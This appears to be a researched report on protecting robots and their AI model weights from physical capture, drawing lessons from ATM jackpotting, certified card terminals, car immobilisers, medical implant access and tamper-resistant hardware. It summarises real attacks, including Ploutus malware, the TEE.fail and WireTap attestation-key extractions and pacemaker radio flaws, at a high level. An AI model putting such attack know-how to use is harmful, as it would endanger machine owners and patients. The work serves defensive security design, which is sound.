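The lower part of a cash machine is a steel safe that holds the banknotes and the dispenser, which counts notes and pushes them out. Under the European standard EN 1143-1, testers attack a sample safe with specified tools and grade it by how long they take to break in. The upper part is a much weaker cabinet that holds the screen, the receipt printer and an ordinary computer, which usually runs Windows. The two parts have separate doors and locks so that technicians can reach the computer without getting near the cash.

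A processor inside a cash machine's keypad encrypts the PIN as the customer types, so the computer in the cabinet never handles the PIN in readable form. If sensors detect someone opening the keypad, the keypad erases its encryption keys and stops working.

The Payment Card Industry Security Standards Council, founded by the card companies, sets the rules for these keypads and for card terminals in shops. Test laboratories score each attack they can devise by the time, skill, inside knowledge, equipment and sample devices it requires. A keypad can pass the main tamper test only if every known attack scores at least 26 points, including at least 13 for carrying out the attack rather than devising it.

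The 13-point rule makes class breaks less likely. In the earlier calculation of when attacking a fleet pays, *C* was the one-time cost of working out an attack and *c* was the cost of carrying it out on each device. A keypad that took a year to crack the first time but five minutes every time after that would have a high *C* but a low *c*, so it would not meet the rule. A robot maker could hold its computers to a similar rule.

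### Jackpotting

Criminals found a way to get money out of cash machines without breaking into the safe or the keypad. In a normal withdrawal, the machine's computer gets approval from the bank and then signals the dispenser to release the cash. Someone who controls the computer can send that signal without approval, an attack called jackpotting.

The attackers need physical access to the cash machine's cabinet, which they most often open with widely available generic keys, according to the FBI's *Increase in Malware Enabled ATM Jackpotting Incidents Across United States* (2026). They install malware, such as a version of Ploutus, that can empty the machine within minutes without a card or an account. It works on several makers' machines with very little change because it exploits Windows.

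This weakness has been known since at least 2010, when the security researcher Barnaby Jack made two cash machines pay out on stage in Las Vegas. Criminals have used the Ploutus malware since 2013, and in February 2026 the FBI was still advising owners to replace the standard locks on their machines.

Official US figures come from several announcements that cover different periods. The Treasury published a total when it sanctioned an alleged jackpotting network (reprinted in Newsroom America, *Treasury Sanctions Tren de Aragua ATM Jackpotting Network After Millions Stolen*, 2026). *Five plead guilty in latest federal ATM jackpotting case* (Greig, 2026) reports a higher total from the FBI's director.

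| Who gave the figure | Period covered | Incidents | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| FBI notice, February 2026 | Since 2020 | 1,900 | Not given |
| FBI notice, February 2026 | 2025 only | Over 700 | Over $20 million |
| FBI director, August 2026 | Since 2021 | Not given | Over $58 million |
| Treasury, September 2026 | Up to August 2025 | Over 1,500 | $40.73 million |

More than a third of the incidents since 2020 happened in 2025. The average loss that year was roughly $29,000 per incident, and a successful attack probably paid more, since some attempts fail. The United States has about half a million cash machines, so 700 incidents would mean that criminals attacked about one machine in 700, which is still enough to support a criminal business.

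### Prosecutions

Most of the federal cases concern a network that prosecutors link to Tren de Aragua, a Venezuelan gang. A grand jury in Nebraska charged 54 people in two indictments in October and December 2025, according to the Justice Department's *Tren De Aragua Members and Leaders Indicted in Multi-Million Dollar ATM Jackpotting*. The case began with the arrest of two men at a cash machine in Lincoln in October 2024. In June 2026 a court sentenced each of them to 78 months in prison and ordered them to repay $1,537,696 jointly, according to the Justice Department's *Two Illegal Aliens Sentenced in International ATM “Jackpotting” Conspiracy*. By then, prosecutors had indicted 96 others.

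The Treasury counted 98 people indicted since 21 October 2025. Greig (2026), in *Alleged ATM malware creator appears in Nebraska court after arrest*, puts the total charged at 120. Cases continued into late November, when Newsroom America's *Venezuelan National, Alleged Tren de Aragua Member Pleads Guilty in New England* (2026) reported a guilty plea over attacks in New England.

The man accused of creating Ploutus pleaded not guilty in October 2026. He and others allegedly made more than $5.4 million from 117 attacks between February 2024 and December 2025, or about $46,000 per attack. Security experts who have followed Ploutus for years haven't been able to verify that he wrote it.

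In the alleged scheme Greig describes, the leader usually sent other people to open the machines, then installed the software remotely. The people on site kept a share of the money and didn't need to understand the software. A robot maker therefore shouldn't assume that a thief with few technical skills is harmless, because an expert could be helping from another country.

Nearly two years passed between the arrests in Lincoln and the alleged leader's first court appearance, and all 700 incidents of 2025 happened during that time. Official figures don't yet show whether the number of attacks fell in 2026.

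### How to protect the weaker cabinet

Several of the FBI's recommendations would also suit a robot. The first group makes it harder to open the cabinet unnoticed. Owners can replace the standard locks, add a second locked barrier, and fit sensors for vibration and temperature. They can also install a code panel that sets off an alarm if someone opens the maintenance hatch without entering the code. The code distinguishes an authorised technician from an intruder with a copied key.

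The second group protects the computer after someone has opened the cabinet. Encrypting the hard drive makes it difficult for someone who removes it to add malicious software. Secure boot, using a security chip called a Trusted Platform Module, can reject altered software. The machine can also block unfamiliar devices and run only programs on an approved list.

Owners can also look for changes that got past these barriers. The FBI recommends keeping a "gold image", a reference copy of the approved software with a cryptographic fingerprint of each file. The owner regularly compares the files on every machine with this copy and treats any difference as a possible break-in. Storing logs centrally also helps, because Ploutus tries to delete evidence of itself from the machine.

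A cash machine can take itself out of service when it detects a suspicious combination of events, such as an open door outside maintenance hours and a newly connected device. Requiring a combination reduces false alarms. A delivery robot could similarly disable its wheels, but stopping in the middle of a road creates a new danger, whereas a cash machine shutting down only annoys customers.

Some evidence suggests that alarms work. In December 2025 a crew tried to jackpot cash machines in two Kansas towns. Both attempts failed and set off police alarms, and police arrested the men within days. According to a prosecutor quoted by Greig, the crew had picked machines whose design it thought made them more vulnerable. Better protection on one model may therefore send some criminals to another.

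### The certified terminals that failed

Drimer, Murdoch and Anderson (2008) showed in *Thinking inside the box* that a card terminal can pass a security evaluation and still be easy to attack. They examined two widely used models, the Ingenico i3300 and the Dione Xtreme, where shop customers inserted their cards and typed in their PINs.

Both models had Visa's approval. According to the news report *Researchers hack 'tamper-proof' PIN terminals* (2008), approval required that defeating a terminal's tamper detection cost more than $25,000 per device, or that inserting a PIN-stealing bug take more than ten hours or be detectable. The researchers found that neither terminal met any of these conditions. An attacker with basic technical skills and physical access to a terminal would need cheap materials and, with practice, a few minutes per device to collect customers' card details and PINs.

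Drimer and colleagues found that the terminals' individual protections mostly worked as intended, and that the main problem was how they were combined. The terminals guarded their own secret keys well, but the card and the terminal exchanged the card details and the PIN without encryption, over a connection that the tamper sensors didn't fully cover. An attacker who read this exchange could get both without the keys.

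Better cards could limit the damage without a stronger case around the terminal. Some chip cards let the terminal encrypt the PIN before sending it to the card. Banks could also make sure that the chip's data wasn't enough to make a working copy of the magnetic stripe, which many foreign cash machines still accepted.

Drimer and colleagues also blamed the certification process. Makers chose and paid the laboratories that evaluated their products, so a strict laboratory risked losing customers to a lenient one. The researchers notified the industry in November 2007 and sent questions to Visa, the makers and others in February 2008. Ingenico didn't reply, according to the study's University of Cambridge page.

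The two terminals are long obsolete and the rules have changed, so we can't infer much from the study about the security of terminals today. It is relevant to robots because it shows that a certificate covers only particular secrets and attacks. A robot maker might buy a processor with certified key storage, then send decrypted camera footage or motor commands over an unprotected cable beside it that the certificate, though accurate, doesn't cover.

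### Going round the strong part

Jackpotting and the terminal attack follow the same pattern. In each case the designers protected the banknotes or the keys well, but the attackers used a less protected part that had legitimate access to what they wanted. In jackpotting, the safe doesn't protect the notes because the dispenser accepts commands from the wrong computer.

Secure designs therefore have to block unauthorized commands as well as protect secrets. The FBI recommends hardware-level permissions between a cash machine's components, so that one part doesn't automatically trust another. Motor controllers that reject a substitute control unit would protect a captured drone in the same way.

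Some criminals use explosives, which better software cannot stop. Gangs in Germany blew up 496 cash machines in 2022, according to the country's federal police. One defence is to put ink cartridges among the notes. The cartridges stain the money when someone forces the safe open. Like the erasure of keys, this tamper response makes the stolen object worthless.

Strong safes and keypads are still useful, because they make direct attacks slow or expensive enough that criminals go round them. But once attackers avoid one part, a maker gains more by improving the weakest remaining part. For a robot with well-encrypted weights, that may be a service port or the link to the motors.

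### What immobilisers did to car theft

An engine immobiliser prevents a car from starting without a valid electronic key. The car and a small chip in the key store the same secret. In a typical modern version, the car sends the chip a random number, and the chip uses the secret to compute a reply. The car makes the same calculation and lets the engine run only if the results match. A thief who breaks the lock or copies the metal part of the key still can't produce the reply.

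The European Union made immobilisers compulsory in all new cars from 1998. In *The Engine Immobiliser* (2016), Jan van Ours and Ben Vollaard used this rule to measure the effect of immobilisers on car theft, with Dutch data on car models from 1995 to 2008. Before the rule, makers and buyers decided which cars had immobilisers. If owners in high-crime areas were more likely to get one, the device would look less effective than it was. Under the rule, a car's year of manufacture largely determined whether it had one.

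Older and newer cars were also on the same streets in the same years, so changes in policing or the economy affected both. This makes the comparison more convincing than a count of thefts before and after 1998. The comparison can't entirely separate the effect of immobilisers from that of other improvements to new cars at about the same time, such as better door locks.

The researchers also had to deal with displacement, in which thieves move from protected cars to unprotected ones. If a fraction *s* of cars has immobilisers, the overall theft rate compared with the rate before is

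*R* = *sa* + (1 − *s*)*b*

Here *a* is the relative theft rate for protected cars and *b* the relative rate for unprotected ones. Suppose half the cars have immobilisers, their theft rate falls to 30 per cent of its old level, and thefts of the others rise by 30 per cent. Protected cars would then be stolen 77 per cent less often than unprotected ones, but *R* would be 0.8, so total thefts would have fallen by only 20 per cent.

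Skilled thieves could still get past immobilisers, but van Ours and Vollaard estimated that the devices reduced the probability of car theft by about 50 per cent on average, after accounting for displacement. Preventing each theft cost about €1,500, far less than a stolen car costs society.

Uniform use was important to this result because thieves had fewer easy alternatives as the share of unprotected cars shrank. If only one robot maker secures its machines, thieves who don't care which robot they get can take another company's.

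Uniform designs also have a drawback, because one flaw can affect many makers' products. In 2012, Roel Verdult, Flavio Garcia and Baris Ege found serious weaknesses in Megamos Crypto, a chip that many car makers used in their immobilisers. Volkswagen won an English court order in 2013 that stopped them from publishing the details, and they published in 2015 after agreeing to remove one sentence. New cars got a better chip, but cars already on the road kept the old one. A requirement for every robot to have a lock would have the same drawback if most makers bought the lock from one supplier.

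### Kia and Hyundai

The United States never required immobilisers, though most makers installed them. In the 2015 model year they were standard on only 26 per cent of Hyundai and Kia models, compared with 96 per cent of other makers' models, according to the Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), a research body funded by insurers. Videos showing how to steal the unprotected cars later spread on social media.

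HLDI found that theft claims in 2021 were nearly twice as common for Hyundais and Kias from the 2015 to 2019 model years as for other makes of the same age. By the first half of 2023, there were about 11 theft claims for every 1,000 insured Hyundais and Kias, at least seven times the rate in early 2020.

Many of the thieves stole the cars to drive rather than to sell. By February 2023 the US road safety regulator knew of at least 14 crashes and eight deaths linked to the thefts. Stealing a machine can therefore be deadly even when the thief isn't trying to make money. The unprotected cars had been on the road for years before thefts surged, so the low theft rate before then didn't prove that the design was secure. Similarly, the fact that thieves have so far mostly left delivery robots alone doesn't prove that the robots are secure.

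That month, the two companies began offering free software for about 8.3 million cars. It lengthened the alarm from 30 seconds to a minute and prevented the engine from starting without the key in the ignition. The keys still had no chip, so the software relied on the owner locking the doors with the remote control. Some models couldn't take the update, and their owners were offered steering-wheel locks.

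In 2024 HLDI compared cars that had received the software update with cars of the same models that hadn't. Theft claims, including those for stolen contents, were 53 per cent lower for the updated cars, and thefts of the whole car were 64 per cent lower.

This is good evidence that the update protected the cars that had it, but it doesn't show that total thefts fell by as much. Some thieves who failed to start an updated car may have moved on to one without the update, which would widen the gap between the two groups. Owners who went to a dealer for the software may also have been more careful about where they parked.

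In December 2025 Hyundai and Kia agreed with the attorneys general of more than 30 US states to offer a metal reinforcement for the ignition, including to owners who already had the software. They also agreed to put immobilisers in all future cars they sell in the United States. Adding protection to millions of cars after selling them took years and two rounds of repairs, and each round depended on owners bringing their cars in.

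Canada has required immobilisers since 2007, so Hyundais and Kias there had them, and the country avoided a comparable wave of joyriding by teenagers copying a video. Immobilisers did much less to stop organised gangs from stealing expensive cars for export. In 2024 the Canadian government estimated that thieves took about 90,000 cars a year. Some thieves now exploit the electronics of keyless cars.

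### How far the comparison applies to robots

A thief who attacks cash machines needs to make a profit on average. If an attempt costs *c*, including the risk of prison, and has probability *p* of yielding *v*, the expected profit is *pv* − *c*. Suppose a success yields $40,000 and an attempt costs $10,000. At a success rate of 70 per cent, the thief makes an average of $18,000 per attempt. If better locks reduce the rate to 20 per cent, the thief loses an average of $2,000 per attempt and has good reason to stop.

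The same locks would do little to deter the rival company in the earlier example, which would spend $250,000 per robot and need to copy the $10 million model only once. Cutting its success rate from 70 to 20 per cent would raise the expected cost of one success from about $357,000 to $1.25 million, and the attack would still be very profitable.

Delay also protects a cash machine better than it protects a robot in a garage. Police can respond to an alarm, so a barrier that delays a criminal for 15 minutes may be enough. The indicted crews allegedly opened a machine and then waited nearby to see whether anyone came.

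The loss figures cover only crimes that someone noticed. Banks notice missing cash and drivers notice missing cars, but a robot's maker may never learn that someone has copied the robot's weights. The decline in car theft therefore can't show that similar barriers would prevent copying.

Someone who wants to use a robot as a weapon may also need only one, but often has alternatives. If a delivery robot is hard to repurpose, they might use an ordinary car or a hobby drone. Barriers to tampering can therefore keep one maker's robots out of an attack without preventing the attack. They matter more when the robot can do something that no easily available machine can.

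The comparison works best for people who would steal a robot to sell, strip or play with. A robot would be worth less to them if its parts didn't work in other robots, and less fun if it didn't start without a valid key. These protections could be cheap and still prevent many thefts if most makers used them. A maker whose robots carry a valuable secret model needs much stronger protection for it, because one successful copy may cost the maker more than it saves by stopping a hundred ordinary thieves.

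## What have medical implants shown about locking people out?

A heart implant can't lock out everyone who lacks the right key, because a doctor who has never met the patient may need access. The same rule works for a cash machine, where the worst result is an annoyed customer.

### The unconscious patient

A pacemaker sends small electrical pulses to a heart that beats too slowly. An implantable defibrillator can also shock a dangerously fast heart back into a normal rhythm. Doctors read and adjust both by radio, using a device called a programmer.

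*Security and Privacy for Implantable Medical Devices* (Halperin, Heydt-Benjamin et al., 2008) describes two opposite ways to control access to an implant. In the first, emergency room staff can use standard equipment to find an unconscious patient's implant, read its data and change its settings, even in a foreign country. In the second, the patient decides exactly which people and devices may connect, and encryption keeps everyone else out.

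An implant that anyone can access helps an unconscious patient but also lets in attackers. Locking it stops them, but emergency staff may then not learn that the implant exists. This can endanger the staff too, because a defibrillator left on could injure a surgeon.

A back door for hospital equipment would allow emergency access, but attackers could use it too. If every hospital's programmer shared one emergency key, there would be a risk of a class break, in which a key stolen from one programmer opens every implant that accepts it.

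A lock prevents more harm than it causes when

*ar* > *ed*

Here *a* is a patient's yearly chance of a serious attack, *r* is the share of attacks that the lock stops, *e* is the yearly chance that a stranger urgently needs access, and *d* is the share of those emergencies in which the lock does comparable harm. Suppose one patient in 1,000 has such an emergency each year and the lock does serious harm in 5 per cent of them. The lock would then harm one patient in 20,000 each year, so it would have to prevent more than one serious attack per 20,000 patients each year to be worthwhile. These figures are invented, but they show why a lock can do more harm than good when attacks are very rare.

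### From one defibrillator to 465,000 pacemakers

In a separate 2008 study, *Pacemakers and Implantable Cardiac Defibrillators*, Halperin and a larger team were the first to show that an outsider could alter a commercial defibrillator by radio. They worked from a few centimetres away, on a device that was not in a patient. According to a summary in *Absence Makes the Heart Grow Fonder* (Denning, Kohno and Fu, 2008), they could read a patient's name and diagnosis from the device, turn off treatment and make it induce a dangerous heart rhythm.

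The industry was slow to respond. In March 2019, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) warned that the radio link in many Medtronic defibrillators was unencrypted and did not check who was connecting (Menon, 2026, *Cybersecurity breaches in medical devices*).

The largest correction so far came in August 2017, for pacemakers that Abbott had acquired when it bought St. Jude Medical. It affected about 750,000 devices, including 465,000 in the United States, according to ITPro's *Pacemakers get update after security flaw found*. Only a highly skilled attacker nearby could have changed a pacemaker's settings or drained its battery, according to the US cybersecurity agency CISA's advisory, *Abbott Laboratories’ Accent/Anthem, Accent MRI, Assurity/Allure, and Assurity MRI Pacemaker Vulnerabilities* (2017). After the update, a pacemaker accepts commands only from devices that can prove they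 are authorised.

Patients had to visit a clinic for the update. It took about three minutes, during which the pacemaker ran in a basic backup mode at 67 beats per minute. The FDA's notice, reprinted in CenterWatch's *Abbott addresses pacemaker hacking fears*, gives the failure rates from St. Jude's earlier updates. About 0.161 per cent of devices went back to their old software, 0.023 per cent lost their settings and 0.003 per cent stopped working completely. At those rates, if all 465,000 US pacemakers had been updated, about 14 would have stopped working.

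Doctors therefore had to compare a small known risk with an unknown one. If a pacemaker failure is as bad as an attack, the update is worthwhile only for patients whose chance of a serious attack is above one in 33,000. Nobody knew of any harm from the flaw among the 465,000 patients. The rule applied earlier to Starship's thefts therefore puts the past risk below about one in 155,000, which would be a reason not to install the update.

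That calculation has two weaknesses. A pacemaker that fails in a clinic is much less dangerous than one that fails in the street, and the FDA advised treating patients who depend on constant pacing where a temporary pacemaker was available. Past safety is also a poor guide to future risk once a flaw is public, as the surge in Kia and Hyundai thefts showed. A security engineer quoted in Fox Business' *Hacking Is a Risk for Pacemakers. So Is the Fix* said doctors had never really had to make this kind of decision.

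The updates went better than the earlier failure rates suggested. By November 2019 doctors had updated about 406,000 pacemakers and defibrillators, and about 130 of the updates (0.032 per cent) had led to complications, according to Abbott's *Clinical Update* (2019). Most of these were discomfort during backup pacing, but about 16 patients needed more surgery. These are the maker's own figures, and doctors may not have reported every minor problem.

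Many patients delayed or declined the update. A study cited in *The Case for a Hippocratic Oath for Connected Medical Devices* found that 25 per cent had it at their next clinic visit. Doctors could instead permanently switch off the radio in certain Abbott defibrillators, as CISA's *Abbott Laboratories Defibrillator* explains, but the patient then lost remote monitoring.

### Letting in the right stranger

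Researchers have proposed many ways to give emergency staff access. The table draws on Halperin and colleagues and on a review by James, Schmitt and colleagues, in *Balancing Security and Safety* (2026).

| Method | How emergency staff get in | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Touch or closeness | They hold a magnet or reader against the patient's chest | Anyone who gets that close counts as authorised |
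| Printed key | They read it from the patient's bracelet or card | It fails if the patient left it at home, and others can copy it |
| Emergency password | They enter a code reserved for emergencies | People forget or mistype codes they rarely use |
| Online permission | The maker or the patient's clinic approves their equipment for a limited time | It fails without a connection |
| Outside guardian | They remove a device that the patient wears | An attacker can remove it too |
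| Automatic detection | The implant relaxes its rules when it senses an emergency | It may misread the signs |

Requiring a reader to be close to the implant works best when the requirement applies throughout the session. Many implanted defibrillators in 2008 needed a reader near the chest only to start a session, and the doctor could then work from further away. A patient could therefore leave the clinic with the implant still open to commands. Halperin and colleagues suggested requiring close contact again at intervals, or ending the session when the implant's motion sensor detects that the patient has stood up.

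Denning and colleagues called their guardian a "cloaker". The implant ignores unknown equipment while the patient wears the cloaker, and accepts any standard programmer when it is missing. Emergency staff don't need a password or even to know that the cloaker exists, as long as they take it off. However, the patient loses protection whenever they forget to wear it or its battery runs out.

An implant can also beep or vibrate when someone connects. An alarm doesn't block anyone, so it can't delay a doctor, but it does little for a patient who is asleep or unconscious. Halperin's larger team built a prototype alarm powered by the incoming radio signal instead of the implant's battery, and checked that people could hear it through layers of bacon and minced beef.

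The battery limits all these designs. Pacemaker and defibrillator batteries last for years without recharging, and replacing the device means surgery. Encryption uses power, and an attacker who repeatedly requests access can drain the battery even if the implant rejects every request.

Patients may also reject a design that works, and a security bracelet, for example, can't protect someone who refuses to wear it. Denning, Borning and colleagues (2010), in *Patients, Pacemakers, and Implantable Defibrillators*, showed mock-ups of eight security systems to 13 people with heart implants and found that participants didn't want some of the technically sound ones. The sample is too small to show how common such objections are.

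James and colleagues conclude that no access method is best for security, speed and accountability at once, and that each one moves the risk to somebody else. For example, access based on physical closeness leaves the risk with the patient, while an emergency password puts more responsibility on the doctor. They drew on earlier research and didn't test how quickly emergency staff can use each method, so the delay each lock causes remains uncertain.

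They also distinguish levels of emergency access, which suggests a way to soften the conflict. A magnet over a pacemaker, for instance, can make it pace at a fixed rate without letting anyone rewrite its software. An emergency doctor often needs only a few simple functions, so the maker can lock the rest more tightly.

### The flaw that patients wanted

In June 2019 Medtronic recalled 11 models of MiniMed insulin pump, which are worn outside the body and deliver insulin through a thin tube under the skin. According to the FDA's *Certain Medtronic MiniMed Insulin Pumps Have Potential Cybersecurity Risks* (2019), someone nearby could connect to a pump by radio and make it deliver too much insulin or none, either of which can be fatal. Medtronic couldn't fix the pumps with an update, so it offered replacements to an estimated 4,000 US patients (American Hospital Association, 2019). The FDA knew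 of no harm to patients.

Some people with diabetes had been using the same weakness to treat themselves. Ordinary pumps delivered insulin at rates the wearer had set in advance, even if their blood sugar was falling overnight. Because the old Medtronic pumps accepted radio commands from equipment Medtronic hadn't made, patients could connect one to a glucose sensor through a small computer. Every few minutes, the computer predicted the wearer's blood sugar and adjusted the insulin. Dana Lewis and others released a design called OpenAPS in 2015. People looked for second-hand pumps because newer ones rejected such commands.

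The homemade systems also had risks. In May 2019 the FDA warned against unauthorised diabetes equipment after a patient using it had an insulin overdose. A doctor quoted in Medical Xpress' *Medtronic recalls some insulin pumps as FDA warns they could be hacked* (2019) worried that attackers could also learn from the instructions patients shared online.

A randomised trial later found that the patients' approach worked. *Open-Source Automated Insulin Delivery in Type 1 Diabetes* (Burnside and colleagues, 2022) compared it with a pump and sensor that didn't adjust insulin automatically, in 97 people aged 7 to 70. After 24 weeks, those with the automatic system spent 71.2 per cent of the time in the target blood-sugar range, against 54.5 per cent for the others. Adjusted for differences at the start, the gain was more than three hours a day. Neither group had a case of severe low blood sugar.

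The trial used a newer pump from another maker, so it supports the patients' software but doesn't show that the old pumps were safe to keep. It does show the value of the treatment, and the people who developed it would have had a much harder time starting if Medtronic had fully secured the pumps from the beginning.

Makers can give owners an authorised way to connect their own software, which offers the same benefit without the flaw. In January 2023 the FDA cleared Tidepool Loop, an app that grew out of patient-built software. Robot owners who want to repair or modify their machines are in a similar position to these patients, although a mistake with a robot can also injure people who never agreed to the risk.

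### What US law now requires

Medtronic's pumps had a flaw that nobody could repair. Congress addressed this problem in December 2022 by adding section 524B to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. A company that applies to sell a "cyber device" must now show "reasonable assurance that the device and related systems are cybersecure", as quoted by the law firm Hogan Lovells. It must also plan how to find and fix flaws after the sale, provide security updates and list the device's software components.

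RAPS, a professional body for regulatory specialists, reports that the FDA interprets "cyber device" to include devices with software that can connect to the internet, even if the maker didn't intend them to. An implant that connects only through a bedside unit could therefore count. But the law applies when a company seeks permission to sell a device, so it does little for older implants already in patients.

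The FDA (2026) reissued its detailed cybersecurity guidance in February. Bloomberg Government's *FDA Cyber Guidance Sets Priorities for Medical Device Companies* (2026) notes that the recommendations aren't binding. But poor security can expose companies to cases under the False Claims Act, a law against defrauding the government, according to Morgan Lewis' *From Vulnerability to Violation* (2025).

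James and colleagues argue that regulators have said too little about emergencies, which encourages makers to choose designs that limit their liability. They want regulators to set a maximum time for emergency access and require a record of every override. That record would have to be reliable. Halperin and colleagues saw an ordinary malfunction cause a defibrillator to record two 2007 events as happening in 2005.

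### From implants to robots

The known attacks on implants are demonstrations. Menon found 18 FDA warnings about medical cybersecurity between June 2013 and January 2025, with no reported injuries or deaths. Only five concerned heart implants or the equipment that communicates with them. An attack could pass for a device fault or a natural heart problem, so some injuries or deaths may have gone unrecognized. Still, there is no sign of a criminal business like jackpotting.

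This record is probably due less to good locks than to the fact that few people want to hurt a particular patient through an implant, and there is no obvious money in it. In 2026 researchers attacked a Biotronik pacemaker from close range and found that it didn't check who was changing its settings or software, according to a newsletter by Laskov (2026), *Hacking a Biotronik cardiac pacemaker*.

Implants also have a protection that robots lack, because the patient is always there. A stranger would find it hard to hold a reader against someone's chest unnoticed, so closeness is at least weak evidence of permission. A captor who keeps a robot in a garage is always close to it, can ignore its alarms, and can remove a guardian device as easily as a paramedic can. Most of the answers in the table would therefore fail against physical capture. The exception is online permission, which a captor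 can't get just by holding the machine.

Some robots share the emergency problem with implants. An exoskeleton is a motorised frame that a person wears, for example to walk after a spinal injury. If the wearer collapses, a paramedic who has never seen that model has to get them out of it. A care robot that freezes while lifting someone from a bed creates the same need.

With these robots, it is often easier than with implants to let rescuers help someone without also handing over control of the device. Pausing a defibrillator helps a surgeon but can kill a patient whose heart then needs a shock. A mechanical release on a care robot's arm could free the person without unlocking the computer, so it would be of little use to a captor who wants to copy the model or change the robot's behaviour. The release would still need careful design, since an exoskeleton that suddenly goes limp could drop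 its wearer. But paramedics wouldn't need a password, so the maker wouldn't have to put an emergency login on every robot, where a captor could find it.

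## How well does tamper-resistant hardware work?

Even a robot without an emergency login carries keys that a captor could look for. Tamper-resistant hardware can keep those keys from most thieves and many owners. There is much less public evidence that it would stop a well-equipped laboratory. Most robots on sale also seem to have only some of the available protections.

### Six steps

Suppose a maker wants a delivery robot to start by itself in the morning, run a secret navigation model all day, and reveal nothing to someone who opens it at night. The maker can build the defence in six steps.

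Tamper resistance starts with a secret key, a number that is different in each robot and fixed in its processor. The factory can burn the key into one-time fuses, or the chip can derive it from random differences between its transistors, using a circuit called a physically unclonable function (PUF). Ordinary software can't read the key and can only have the chip compute other keys from it, so a captor who removes the storage drive doesn't get the key. This assumes that nobody stole a copy at the factory and that the chip has no useful side channel.

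Secure boot keeps altered software from starting. It works only if the permanent program that runs first has no serious flaw and the maker's signing key is still secret. The robot must also reject old versions of its software, because their signatures remain valid even after someone finds a flaw in them. It can do this by keeping a counter that only goes up and refusing any version numbered below it.

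In the third step, the maker encrypts the weights and ties their key to the approved software. One widely used scheme, called DICE, works roughly like this:

*K* = *H*(*S*, *H*(program))

The chip uses its secret, *S*, and the program's fingerprint, computed by the function *H*, to derive *K*, the key that unlocks the weights. If a captor changes the program, its fingerprint changes, the chip computes a different *K*, and the weights stay encrypted. A genuine update changes *K* too, so the maker has to prepare the new key before the robot installs the update. The scheme assumes that the approved program can't be made to reveal the weights. It also doesn't protect the decrypted weights in the robot's memory. A trusted execution environment can protect them, but only if it covers the chip that runs the neural network.

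Attestation lets the operator refuse to send orders or new keys to an altered robot. This works only if the software the chip measured is the software that runs, and nobody has extracted the key that signs the reports. Researchers showed in 2025 and 2026 that each of these conditions can fail.

These four steps depend heavily on one another. If each had an independent 5 per cent chance of a serious flaw, and one flaw were enough for the captor to succeed, the chance that all four held would be 0.95⁴, or about 81 per cent.

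The fifth step is an enclosure that detects intrusion. A common design wraps the computer in a foil containing a mesh of very fine wires, and a small circuit detects breaks or changes in the mesh's electrical properties. This can catch someone who drills through the case without opening the lid. The circuit needs constant power, and it has to distinguish drilling from ordinary jolts, such as the robot hitting a pothole.

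The last step is to erase the secrets when the sensors detect an intrusion. Overwriting 6 gigabytes of weights at 100 megabytes per second would take a minute, but the robot can instead erase the 32-byte key that decrypts them, which is almost instant. It also has to clear the decrypted weights from its working memory. Erasure fails if the captor can disable the erasure circuit first or if another copy of the key exists.

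### Four levels of protection

FIPS 140-3 is the US government's standard for cryptographic modules, the hardware or software that stores and uses keys. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published it in 2019 and based it on an international standard, ISO/IEC 19790. FIPS 140-3 has four levels, and the requirements for physical security are roughly as follows.

| Level | Physical protection | What this would mean for a robot's computer |
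|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary production-quality parts | A circuit board in a case that anyone can unscrew |
| 2 | An opaque case with tamper-evident seals or pick-resistant locks | Numbered seals, and someone who checks them |
| 3 | A strong case or hard resin, a circuit that erases keys when someone opens a cover, and protection or testing against abnormal temperatures and voltages | A sealed computer that loses its keys during an ordinary repair |
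| 4 | An envelope that detects penetration from any direction and erases the keys at once, plus sensors for abnormal temperatures and voltages | The kind of protection banks buy for their most valuable keys |

A typical robot computer would probably meet only level 1. It is a commercial board inside a case held together by screws and designed mainly to keep out dust and water. Level 4 is meant for places with no other physical protection, such as a pavement.

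As with the card terminals, even a level 4 certificate covers only part of the machine. IBM's 4758, a security card for banks and other large organisations, was the first device to reach that level under an earlier version of the standard. In 2001 Mike Bond and Richard Clayton of the University of Cambridge showed that an insider with certain permissions could extract keys through the card's banking software without touching the enclosure. IBM corrected the software.

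### The warning from 1996

Ross Anderson and Markus Kuhn reviewed attacks on smartcards and other security chips in *Tamper Resistance: A Cautionary Note* (1996). Pay-television pirates routinely broke smartcards and could make thousands of counterfeits after opening one card. Anderson and Kuhn also found a weakness in a chip that a government signals agency had described as "the most secure processor generally available".

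"Tamper Resistance: A Cautionary Note" (Anderson and Kuhn, 1996) uses an IBM classification that sorts attackers into clever outsiders, knowledgeable insiders and funded organisations. It advises designers to think carefully about what happens when a device fails, instead of assuming it won't.

Tamper-resistant chips have improved a great deal in thirty years, and a modern bank card is much harder to break than a pay-TV card from 1996. However, a robot's captor has as much time and privacy to attack its chips as pay-TV pirates had.

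### Attacks for under $1,000

The best recent test of the warning involves trusted execution environments in servers. The main ones are Intel's SGX and TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, and Nvidia offers a version for its AI chips. Cloud companies use them to assure customers that even the companies' own staff can't read their data.

In September and October 2025, researchers published three attacks that rely on physical access to a server. Researchers at KU Leuven and two British universities developed one of them, Battering RAM, and KU Leuven said in a release that the hardware for it costs less than 50 euros. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by an employee of Ritual, a company that relies on TEEs (trusted execution environments), gives the costs of the other two.

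| Attack | Cost of equipment | What failed |
|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Under €50 | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP, on servers with an older type of memory (DDR4) |
| WireTap | Under $1,000 | Intel SGX on servers with DDR4 |
| TEE.fail | About $1,000 | The newer Intel and AMD protections, on servers with current memory (DDR5), and Nvidia's attestation |

WireTap took less than 45 minutes to extract the key that signs attestation reports. The researchers used the key to get a fake machine accepted on a blockchain company's test network, which then sent the machine a secret meant only for protected servers. TEE.fail produced a report with nonsensical software measurements that still passed at Intel's highest level of trust. The essay says TEE.fail took about 15 minutes, but an article quoted in Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) says it took three minutes and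 adds that the attacker must also control the server's operating system.

The chipmakers replied that they had never promised to stop physical attacks of this kind. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) says the research doesn't change the company's position that such attacks are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no fix for the same reason.

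Customers could easily have expected more protection. Wilke (2025) describes memory encryption as the feature that prevents physical attacks, in a doctoral thesis on these products completed four months before TEE.fail.

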